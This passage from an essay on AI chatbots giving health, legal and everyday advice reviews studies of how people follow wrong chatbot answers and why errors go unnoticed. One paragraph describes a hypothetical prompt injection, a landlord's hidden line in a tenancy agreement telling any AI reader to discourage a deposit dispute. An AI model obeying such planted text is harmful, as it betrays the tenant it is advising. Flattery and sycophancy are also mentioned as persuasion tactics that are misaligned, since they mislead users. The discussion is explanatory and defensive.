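A chatbot can sometimes look a fact up instead of asking for it. Memory of earlier conversations would have let it use what Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's volunteers had already told it about their health. A web search lets it find a change in the law made after its training. Access to files could give it a prescription list, a tenancy agreement or, in the bonus dispute, the employment contract. The chatbot then doesn't rely on the user to know what matters, which is the hardest part of describing one's own problem.

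A chatbot may have a fact and still not use it, as with the investment models that barely responded to a client's age or income. Records also go out of date. Suppose a chatbot saved a note last year that a user takes no regular medicines, and a doctor has since prescribed a blood thinner. The note is worse than no note, because it gives the chatbot a reason not to ask. With the payoffs from the ibuprofen model, skipping the question is worthwhile only if the chance of such a change is below 1%. If the note is dated, the chatbot can at least judge how far to trust it or ask whether anything has changed.

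Search results and documents can also contain text that someone planted to influence the advice. A landlord could hide a line in a tenancy agreement telling any AI system that reads it to advise the tenant against disputing the deposit. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information rather than as commands, and to be sceptical of unreliable websites. An advisor that follows this rule would ignore the landlord's instruction and could warn the tenant about it. The rule offers less protection against false information, such as a claim in the agreement that the law lets the landlord keep the deposit. The advisor has to know or check the law to reject that claim.

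More access also means less privacy, both for the user and for other people. The immigration lawyer's warning about undocumented clients applies to files as much as to questions. A user who wants advice about a quarrel could also let the chatbot read months of messages from their partner. Seeing the partner's own words would make the chatbot's view less one-sided, but the partner never agreed to let it read them.

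Finally, giving a chatbot access to records can make people think it sees everything. Someone who has connected their medical records may stop mentioning their medicines because they assume the chatbot already has the list. If one prescription came from a clinic whose records aren't connected, nobody will bring it up. The person's silence is therefore weaker evidence that they have nothing to report. A chatbot that relies on records should say which ones it has seen and how old they are.

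### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The question about ibuprofen is clear, but it leaves out which other medicines the person takes, and a model could follow the instruction fully without ever asking about them. HealthBench's context-seeking theme comes closer to what is needed, because it treats a missing clinical detail as a reason to ask even when the request is clear.

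Other parts of the constitution do apply to the ibuprofen case. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information the user would probably want, which would include a warning about blood thinners. It also wants Claude to consider the person's final goals as well as the immediate request, which the chatbots advising homeowners on halting a sheriff's sale failed to do.

The constitution lists unnecessary clarifying questions among the habits that make Claude annoying, but only for "simple agentic tasks", meaning small jobs that the model carries out for the user, such as renaming a set of files. This is not a reason to avoid asking a patient what medicines they take. Two other habits on the list, adding excessive caveats and answering medical, legal or financial questions poorly out of too much caution, are more relevant to advice. A model trying to avoid them might leave out a caveat that the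 user needs.

The constitution's fullest account of Claude's narrow view comes in a passage about independent action rather than advice. In its example, Claude finds evidence of a massive fraud while working for a company, and the question is whether it should act on its own initiative, such as by alerting the authorities. Anthropic urges caution because Claude often has little context and may not know of an innocent explanation. Claude can't always verify claims, gather more information or consult a colleague. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. And because Claude operates at scale, it can repeat the same error across many conversations. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over more drastic steps.

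Missing context affects advice just as much, but calls for a different response. An AI system that isn't sure about a fraud can usually hold back without making things worse, but withholding advice leaves the user without help, and the constitution says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Facts are also often easier to verify when giving advice, because the user can check the label on a bottle or read out a clause in a contract, whereas in the fraud case the people Claude could ask may be the ones committing the fraud. Advice about a quarrel falls in between, since the user can answer questions but doesn't know the other side.

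Deliberate deception is probably a minor problem when people ask about their own health, because they would mainly be harming themselves. It matters more in disputes, where someone may want an apparently neutral verdict to show the other party. Errors at scale may be an even greater concern when a model gives advice than when it acts on its own, because evidence of a massive fraud will rarely turn up, but a great many people ask about painkillers. A doctor who forgets to ask about blood thinners one evening endangers one patient, while a model that habitually fails to ask endangers everyone who takes a blood thinner and doesn't mention it when asking about painkillers. The developer can correct the habit for all of them at once, if anyone discovers it.

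A person decides whether to follow a model's advice, and this safeguard is missing when the model acts alone. That is a good reason to let a model advise on less information than it would need to act. The strength of that reason depends on whether the person could spot a mistake in the advice.

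## Can people tell when the advice is wrong?

People mostly can't tell when the advice is wrong if the advice is all they have. In recent experiments, they followed wrong answers from chatbots almost as readily as right ones, and grew more confident when they did. They did better when they already had a good answer of their own, when someone told them the correct answers afterwards and, to a lesser extent, when mistakes cost them money.

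### Does a bad record put people off?

Jones and colleagues ran four versions of their quiz experiment to see whether people learn which advisors to rely on. In each, participants discussed their answers to five two-choice questions with an advisor. On the first four questions, the advisor argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to its answer.

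In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, and the advisor was right about half the time. In the third, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% sure on average), so the advisor was always wrong. The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer, with and without feedback on the correct answers.

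| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and right, with feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference to how much people relied on it. With feedback, people relied less on the bad advisor, but 61% of those who were unsure still followed it when it had just been wrong four times in a row. People in that group said they would be unlikely to follow its advice in a real situation, with an average rating of 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

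Every advisor was wrong in the last conversation, whatever its record, so the 67% who followed the reliable advisor were misled. After seeing it proved right four times, they gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Among people who had received no feedback, 38% did the same. Feedback therefore made people less likely to follow a bad advisor, but more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong.

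People had some ability to detect false arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, which mostly concerned questions they felt sure about, participants without feedback came to accept the advisor's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But those who had resisted a wrong answer were just as willing to follow the same advisor later. They seem to have doubted the claim without concluding anything about the advisor.

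### Chatbots compared with human advisors

In the fourth experiment, some participants discussed the questions with a chatbot and others with another participant. Both kinds of advisor were told to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. In first conversations where the participant and advisor disagreed, before the advisor had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and can only be lost.

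The researchers didn't tell participants whether their advisor was a person or a machine, but 94% of those talking to the chatbot correctly guessed that it was a machine. The chatbot also made better arguments. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. So the experiment can't separate the effect of trust in AI from the effect of a well-informed case.

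Human advisors were less convincing when they were wrong. In the last conversation, they persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The chatbot's rates were 78% and 63%. Its smaller gap may be due to chance, since the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant. The human advisors were ordinary members of the public, and many didn't understand the answers they had to defend, so the results are weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a doctor or lawyer.

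### How often people accept a wrong answer

Jones and colleagues told their advisors to persuade, while Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied a chatbot that people could consult or ignore. They gave 359 people seven puzzles from a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

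Of the 359 participants, 238 had a chatbot beside each puzzle. The researchers had secretly set it to give the correct answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer on the rest, each with a short explanation. People opened the chat for about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

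The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people were likely to think of the wrong answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. The 121 people who had no chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had one got 71.0% right where it was set to be correct and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong, so right advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 14.

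On average, people with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time got about 51% of the puzzles right, slightly more than people without one. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was wrong on one puzzle in twenty, they would get 69% right. Following the more accurate chatbot without checking its answers could be a good policy for puzzles like these, even though it guarantees some mistakes.

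People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

These mistakes are easy to catch. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Many participants evidently skipped this check, which takes a few seconds, and that suggests they lacked motivation more than ability. A third experiment by Shaw and Nave supports this. When Shaw and Nave paid people 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right, people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often (92.2%, up from 87.6%), so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The experiment doesn't show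 whether the pay or the feedback helped, because people received both.

Someone with a sore knee has a strong motive to get the answer right, but no equivalent of adding up the prices.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Someone who realises they don't know whether a drug is safe has a reason to phone a pharmacist. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI removes such doubt. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. They picked details that rarely appear in written text, because the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could answer, leave a blank or write that they didn't know.

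In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat that used prerecorded replies from the model, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, like the summaries above search results, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

Across the last three experiments, accuracy among people with no money at stake fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Some people must have given up correct answers they had, or would have worked out, for the model's wrong ones. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average among people with no money at stake rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it.

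Some groups earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment that reminded people of this rule before every question, those without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, while those with AI declined 8% and got 16% right. At these rates, the average person would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. The money helped a little, as people with AI who weren't offered it declined only 2% and got 11% right.

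Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone used to chatbots could reasonably have expected a good answer. Chatbots know a lot about films, and when the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. The results are better evidence that nothing about the wrong answers made people suspicious. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right, in which case following it instead would often be an improvement.

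### What people judge by

People who can't assess an answer directly have to judge it by something else, such as how long or how assured it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They then compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which users don't normally see. In their hypothetical example, the model is 46% confident in its answer and the reader is 95% confident.

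People tended to overestimate how often the models' answers were right. The models' internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did, so the explanations left out useful information. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the explanations open with wording that matched the model's internal confidence, expressing uncertainty when confidence was low, and both gaps narrowed. They used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o), and newer ones may express uncertainty differently. This change also helps only when the model's confidence is low, and a model that hasn't been told about the blood thinner would probably have high confidence in its advice about ibuprofen.

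People can pick up a human advisor's doubt from a frown or a slow reply. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer points out that chatbots offer fewer such cues, and that people may not be sceptical enough of dubious claims stated with confidence.

People are also more likely to accept a wrong answer when the advisor argues for it. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation for some participants with a one-line message giving the advisor's answer and no reasons. In the last round, the answer was always wrong, so the conversation could only add arguments for a false conclusion. Of the people who had a conversation, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the one-line message.

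The odds that people were persuaded were also about 1.8 times as high when the chatbot flattered them, after controlling for its other tactics. This correlation may arise partly because the chatbot flattered people who were already changing their minds. Flattery isn't necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5, the chatbot in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations on comparable questions, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

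People can also come to trust advisors who confidently agree with them, as in earlier work by Pescetelli and Yeung that Jones and colleagues describe. Using agreement this way is sound for someone whose own opinions are usually right, since a good advisor will then agree with them more often than a bad one. But 45% of the answers that Jones and colleagues' participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Judging an advisor by its agreement with beliefs like these would reward it for repeating people's mistakes. It can also lead people to prefer an advisor that takes their side, as they did with chatbots in the conflicts studied by Cheng and colleagues.

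But people don't always want an advisor that recommends what they would choose. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. When asked which they would rather consult, people picked the third 40% of the time and the other two about 30% each.

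The researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some people may have agreed with the advice meant to oppose their view. The preference also weakened when participants chose an advisor for new tasks, and the share who wanted none of the three advisors rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting one act on their behalf. People do pay attention to reasons, but the dilemmas had no correct answer, so the study doesn't show that this attention would help anyone find a mistake. An appeal to family loyalty can sound right to someone who values family even if the advisor has misunderstood what the family needs.

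### Who resists wrong advice

Jones and colleagues found that people were best protected from wrong advice when they were already sure of a correct answer. From their pooled data on chatbots, they estimate that people who began 50% confident were about equally likely to accept a true claim and a false one. At 90% confidence, people were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one, almost entirely because those who were confident and right were harder to mislead. This is little help to most people who ask for advice, since they usually ask about things they are unsure of, like the person with the sore knee, who had no answer of their own.

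People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were also harder to persuade, but a fairly large difference in the trait (one standard deviation) reduced the advisor's success by only about 4 points. People who rated themselves as experts in physics, logic or probability got more questions in those subjects right at the start but were no better at resisting the advisor.

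Similarly, in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with higher need for cognition and higher scores on a short reasoning test did better when the chatbot was wrong, while those who trusted AI more did worse. Familiarity with AI may not help. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a study led by Aalto University in which people using ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done. Those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI overestimated more.

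### When people ignore good advice

Older research found the opposite problem. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an advisor's opinion, but would be more accurate if they averaged it with their own. Someone who guesses that a repair will cost £100 and hears £160 from an advisor would typically settle on about £120, although £130 is likely to be more accurate.

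People can be particularly reluctant to take advice from a machine. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, a term associated with Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 work on how people react to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. Jones and colleagues cite both and conclude that people trust computers too little in some circumstances and too much in others.

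Participants in the chatbot experiments also underused advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or not at all, although it would have given them the correct answer about half the time. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, many people saw a relevant condition in the conversation but left it out of their final answer. When Jones and colleagues' advisor gave a correct answer with no reasons or feedback, only 25% of the people who disagreed switched to it.

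The two tendencies are easier to reconcile if people's reactions depend on whether they see the mistakes. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, where everyone got feedback, 90% of people came to agree with a chatbot that had been right every time and 55% with one that had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Known mistakes therefore reduced agreement with the chatbot far more than agreement with a person. It makes sense to distrust an advisor that is wrong half the time, but someone who abandons a chatbot that is right 95% of the time because of one embarrassing error may end up worse off. When people don't see the mistakes, as is often the case in everyday life, nothing triggers the aversion.

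People can sometimes learn how good an advisor is without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people estimated the dates of historical events with the help of an advisor's estimates. Anyone with a rough idea of the period can tell that an advisor who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is a poor one, and that an advisor who gives a range of nine centuries doesn't know the date. Judging an advisor this way requires some knowledge of the subject and a question whose answers can be obviously far off. Advice that only chooses between two answers, such as whether or not to take ibuprofen, offers fewer clues.

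### What the experiments leave untested

Everyday chatbots are wrong much less often than the ones in these studies. The model in the film experiments failed on almost every question because the researchers had looked for questions it would fail, and Shaw and Nave made theirs fail on about half. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often chatbots mislead people, which also depends on how often the chatbots are wrong.

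The scripted errors may also have been unusually hard to resist. Jones and colleagues told their models to defend the assigned answer, and when that answer was false, the models backed down in only 8% of conversations. An ordinary chatbot that makes an unscripted error might correct itself when the user objects, although a sycophantic one might also abandon a correct answer. Most of the tasks were quiz questions with little at stake. People may think harder about their own health, just as Shaw and Nave's paid participants thought harder about their puzzles.

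None of these studies tested whether people notice when advice is wrong because of a fact only they know. The film questions and puzzles contained everything an expert would need, so people needed more knowledge of the subject or more care to catch a wrong answer. By contrast, the answer to the ibuprofen question is right for most people who ask, and the user already knows the fact that makes it wrong for them.

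When an AI advisor doesn't know which medicines someone takes, that person could find the error easier to catch, because they know this better than anyone. The error could also be harder to catch, because people in the experiments resisted advice that contradicted something they firmly believed, and "ibuprofen is fine for a few days" contradicts nothing this person believes. Whether people notice the problem probably depends largely on whether the advisor states its assumptions. A researcher could test this by giving all participants a made-up medical history and the same answer to a question, but adding "as long as you take no other medicines" for one group, then counting how many people in each group notice the problem.

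## Why do some errors go undetected?

People can discover that advice was wrong by reading it, checking it against another source, or seeing what happens after they follow it. Often, none of these reveals an error that comes from a narrow view. The person on a blood thinner sees no reason to doubt the ibuprofen answer, so they don't open the leaflet, where they would have found a warning. If they take the tablets, they will probably come to no harm and conclude that the advice was good.

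### Caught on reading or by checking a source

One reader may miss an error that another sees at a glance. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) describes a visitor to the Californian mountain who had printed an AI-generated map. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger there, called it "terrible, like really bad." He could tell by looking at it, but the visitor had thought it worth printing. Meyers didn't say which tool drew the map or what the visitor had asked for.

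Meyers also met a woman camping in a prohibited area, who told him she was there because ChatGPT had said she could camp. Such an answer doesn't look wrong, but a call to a ranger station would have exposed the mistake. If no ranger had come past, she might have gone home believing the advice was right. It isn't known whether she had named the exact spot or asked about the mountain in general, so the error could have come from either a false claim or a narrow view of her situation. Invented legal citations also look real until someone searches for the case.

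Some errors go undetected because the answer seems plausible, so people have no reason to check it. Al-Sibai, in *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, quotes a user who wondered how often they "just accept the wrong information as truth" without checking it. The user couldn't tell from the errors they had caught.

### Caught by the outcome

At the end of August 2026, three novice hikers planned a climb of Mount Shasta with Google's chatbot Gemini. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they reached the summit at about 7 p.m., although rangers recommend turning back at noon. One of them fell and injured a knee on the way down, and the group spent the night in a canyon. Rescuers found them the next morning exhausted, hungry and thirsty. The sheriff's office said Gemini had advised them to bring "far less food and water than their group required".

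The hikers knew within a day that something had gone wrong, but people still disagree about how much the advice was to blame. Meyers thought the advice "wasn't terrible information" and that the hikers had made bad decisions. The sheriff's account rests on what the hikers told a deputy, and nobody appears to have published their conversation with Gemini. It isn't known how much water Gemini recommended or whether the hikers told it they were novices.

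The packing advice may have been reasonable for the trip they had planned, since an eight-hour climb doesn't require two days' food. In that case, the worse mistake was the eight-hour estimate. Complex reports that the estimate came from Gemini and that the trip took about sixteen hours. A chatbot that doesn't know how fast a group climbs can still give advice that allows for a slow climb. For example, the Forest Service tells climbers to carry enough food and water for "a long day or two", according to a statement reported in FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*.

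*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes harm that took much longer to appear. A 60-year-old man who had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide he bought online. Three months later he went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

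A man developed bromism after seeking diet advice from ChatGPT, but his doctors never saw the conversation. They thought ChatGPT had probably described replacing chloride with bromide for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. If the man got a similar answer, it may have been correct for some uses of chloride but dangerous for his diet. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI responded to questions about the case by pointing to its terms of service.

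### Why outcomes often teach nothing

The man poisoned by bromide was obviously ill, but he blamed his neighbour. The poison had made him paranoid and less able to work out what was wrong. At first he told the doctors that he took no medicines or supplements. His blood test registered the bromide as chloride, giving a falsely high chloride reading for someone who had been avoiding chloride. The doctors worked out the cause with help from poison control specialists. He had also had acne, tiredness and trouble sleeping. If a smaller dose had caused only these symptoms, he might never have connected them with his salt.

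Even someone who suspects the advice often can't tell whether it caused the harm. If the painkiller caused all of the doubling in bleeding risk in the European research described earlier, half of the people who bled while taking a painkiller with their blood thinner would have bled without the painkiller, and none of them could find out whether they were in that half.

Good outcomes can also mislead people. Suppose that 2 in 100 people who take ibuprofen with a blood thinner for a week have a serious bleed. The other 98 would have less pain and no serious bleed, so most people who follow the dangerous advice to combine these drugs would have a personal reason to think it is safe. Jones and colleagues gave people much more useful feedback in their quiz experiments by telling them whether each answer was correct.

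### The path not taken

Some advice, when followed, prevents the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice not to apply for a job because they lack the experience never learns whether they would have got it. The same is true of someone who follows advice not to make an offer on a house or ask an estranged brother to meet.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Their example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the records contain no such outcome for the defendants the judge detained. Let $Y=1$ mean that a defendant would fail to return if released, let $D=1$ mean that the judge releases them, and let $X$ stand for everything in the file. Anyone choosing a bail policy wants to know

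$$P(Y=1\mid X)$$

but the records reveal only

$$P(Y=1\mid X,\ D=1)$$

The two are equal if, among defendants with the same file, those the judge released were as likely to return as those the judge detained would have been. But judges also react to things that aren't in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so the two groups may differ in ways the records can't show.

Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot whether to apply for a job. It encourages 600 and discourages 400, and they all follow its advice. Of the 600 who apply, 150 get the job. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have got it, so the chatbot may have wrongly discouraged anywhere from none to 40% of the people who asked. Following up the 600 applicants won't narrow that range. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes bounds based on the same reasoning,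 one assuming that all of the unseen cases would have turned out badly and the other that none would.

People who ignore the advice provide some evidence of whether it was right. Suppose 40 of the 400 people the chatbot discouraged apply anyway, and 10 of them get the job. Their 25% success rate is the same as that of the people the chatbot encouraged, which suggests that its advice was worthless. But the 40 may have applied because they knew something they hadn't told the chatbot, such as that a former boss was on the hiring panel. In that case, their success rate is little evidence of how the other 360 would have done.

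Lakkaraju and colleagues partly get around the problem by using differences in how lenient judges are. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would have detained, so their behavior can be observed. Similarly, a chatbot that encouraged more people to apply would make it possible to observe outcomes for people whom a more discouraging one would have put off. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling some of the gaps with the experts' own decisions where the experts consistently agree, which works only if they agree because they are right.

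The hidden errors also harm different people from the visible ones. D'Amour once advised a small-loan company that had repayment data only for applicants its loan officers had approved. Approving someone who then defaults costs the lender money, while refusing someone who would have repaid mainly harms the applicant and never shows up in the data. A company that offers a chatbot faces a similar problem. It may get bad press if the chatbot's advice sends someone up a mountain without enough water, but if the advice discourages a thousand qualified people from applying for jobs, that harm will go unreported. A developer that learned only from visible failures would therefore tend to make its chatbot's advice too cautious.

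### How a better model can hide more of its errors

People judge a chatbot by the errors they notice, so an improvement can look larger than it is. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 answers from an older model and 1,000 from a better one. The user doesn't check the answers, so they notice errors only while reading them or after seeing the outcome.

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
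| Errors caught on reading | 40 | 5 |
| Errors caught from the outcome | 20 | 10 |
| Errors never noticed | 40 | 35 |
| True error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Error rate the user sees | 6% | 1.5% |
| Chance that an answer is wrong if it looks fine on reading | 6.3% | 4.5% |

The better model makes half as many errors as the older one, but the user misses 70% of them instead of 40%, and so notices a quarter as many.

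The last row matters most to someone deciding whether to follow an answer, because they have already thrown out the answers that looked wrong. Of the answers that remained, 60 of 960 were wrong with the older model and 45 of 995 with the better one. The risk that an answer that looks fine is wrong therefore fell by only a little more than a quarter.

The user could even end up worse off with the better model. Suppose they used to look up half of the older model's plausible answers and caught every error in the ones they checked. They would have acted on about 30 wrong answers in every 1,000. If they stop checking because the better model's visible record is good, they will act on 45 wrong answers in every 1,000.

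These results depend on the assumption that progress removes visible errors faster than hidden ones. If the better model had halved every kind of error, the user would have seen the rate fall from 6% to 3%, which would have accurately reflected the improvement.

### Do visible errors go first?

There is some evidence that errors go undetected, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The labelling model marked 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of these failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% they did, and the other 9% were mixed.

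The 79% may include failures that users noticed. The most common pattern was that the user left, and some may have left because they saw that the answer was bad. The share of invisible failures was 50% in conversations where the user sent more than one message and so had a chance to complain.

Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the opening messages to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But the people who wrote the messages never saw the new answers, so they couldn't have complained about them. This result therefore can't show whether visible errors disappeared faster than invisible ones.

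In the original answers to the 2,000 messages, the labelling models found 74 that drifted off topic and 7 that repeated themselves. They found neither fault in the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Faults that are harder to notice, and that lead to bad advice when a fact is missing, declined proportionally much less. Answers that went ahead without a clarifying question fell from 790 to 434, and answers that silently assumed something fell from 316 to 199.

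The accuracy of the counts depends on the models that made them. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their labelling models could reliably find failures partly because they were much more capable than the models in the old conversations. That advantage mostly disappears when Claude Opus 4.6 judges newer models, including itself. The labelling models also relied on the conversation, so they would have missed an answer that was dangerous only because of something the user hadn't mentioned.

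Asking a chatbot the same question twice can reveal an error, because chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness and a wrong answer may change. But some errors go undetected because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put trivia and science questions to open models of various sizes. When a model got a question wrong, they had it answer 15 more times. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied, but about as many of the consistent ones, or slightly more.

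Automatic checks can also miss errors that a model repeats consistently. One common method flags an answer as doubtful if the model gives different answers when asked again. Tan and colleagues tested this method on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between answers, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that stayed the same. The models were fairly small by current standards, and the study compared models of different sizes rather than successive versions of a chatbot.

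Developers may also concentrate on visible errors because users report them. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors and found that its claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's. If a company also used such reports to choose its training material, it would mostly correct the errors that people can see.

OpenAI's figures for a later model don't fit this explanation as well. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in conversations that users had flagged, but 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine and law. If progress mainly removed the errors users notice, one might expect a larger improvement in the flagged conversations. However, those conversations were especially challenging, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and both come from OpenAI's own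 tests.

### Errors that many users share

People often check surprising advice by asking a friend, but this may add nothing if the friend asks the same chatbot. Suppose five friends consult five different advisors, each wrong on one question in ten, and the advisors' mistakes are unrelated. All five would be wrong on the same question only once in 100,000 questions. If the friends instead all use one chatbot that has the same error rate and gives everyone the same answers, all five will be wrong together on one question in ten. Their agreement will make the wrong answer look well supported.

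An error can go undetected when everyone gets the same wrong answer, because nobody has a different one to compare it with. Suppose every tenant in a building asks the same chatbot how much notice their landlord must give, and it gives them all the old, shorter period, so they all move out early. If one tenant had got better advice and stayed another month, the others might have asked why.

A chatbot from another company may catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues looked at questions to which one model consistently gave the same wrong answer. A model from another developer consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. But the questions tested general knowledge and, unlike the message about the sore knee, contained all the information needed to answer them.

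### What a provider can see

The company that runs a chatbot can look for patterns across millions of conversations, while each user sees only their own. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* puts the share of answers in real use with at least one major false claim at 20.6% for GPT-4o and 11.6% for the main version of GPT-5. Individual users couldn't have worked out these rates, because they would have had to know which of their answers were wrong.

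Checking whether claims are true would still miss many errors caused by a narrow view, probably including the ibuprofen answer. A provider could find more of them by comparing advice with what the same users reveal in other conversations, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did with their volunteers' histories. This would require searching people's health conversations for facts they may not have expected the provider to connect.

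The provider could also estimate how often its ibuprofen answer was unsafe without knowing what happened to the people who got it. It could add a sentence telling people not to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, and count how many reply that they take one. If 300 out of 10,000 did, probably at least 3% of the people who got the old answer had received unsafe advice.

Providers rarely see what happens after their AI gives advice. They learn that someone had a stomach bleed only if that person comes back and mentions it, and people harmed by the advice may be less likely to return. Public registries collect some cases from across companies. The AI Incident Database includes the bromide report, and the OECD's incident monitor lists the Mount Shasta rescue. Such registries can include only errors that someone noticed and traced to an AI system, and their accounts may be incomplete. For example,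 the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026) attributes the harm to overreliance on the chatbot but omits the ranger's view that the hikers had made bad decisions of their own.

Outsiders can't easily check what AI companies measure. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes how OpenAI tested the model, gave "barely any details" about the company's internal test for false claims, not even the number of questions.

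## Which checks catch the errors of such an advisor?

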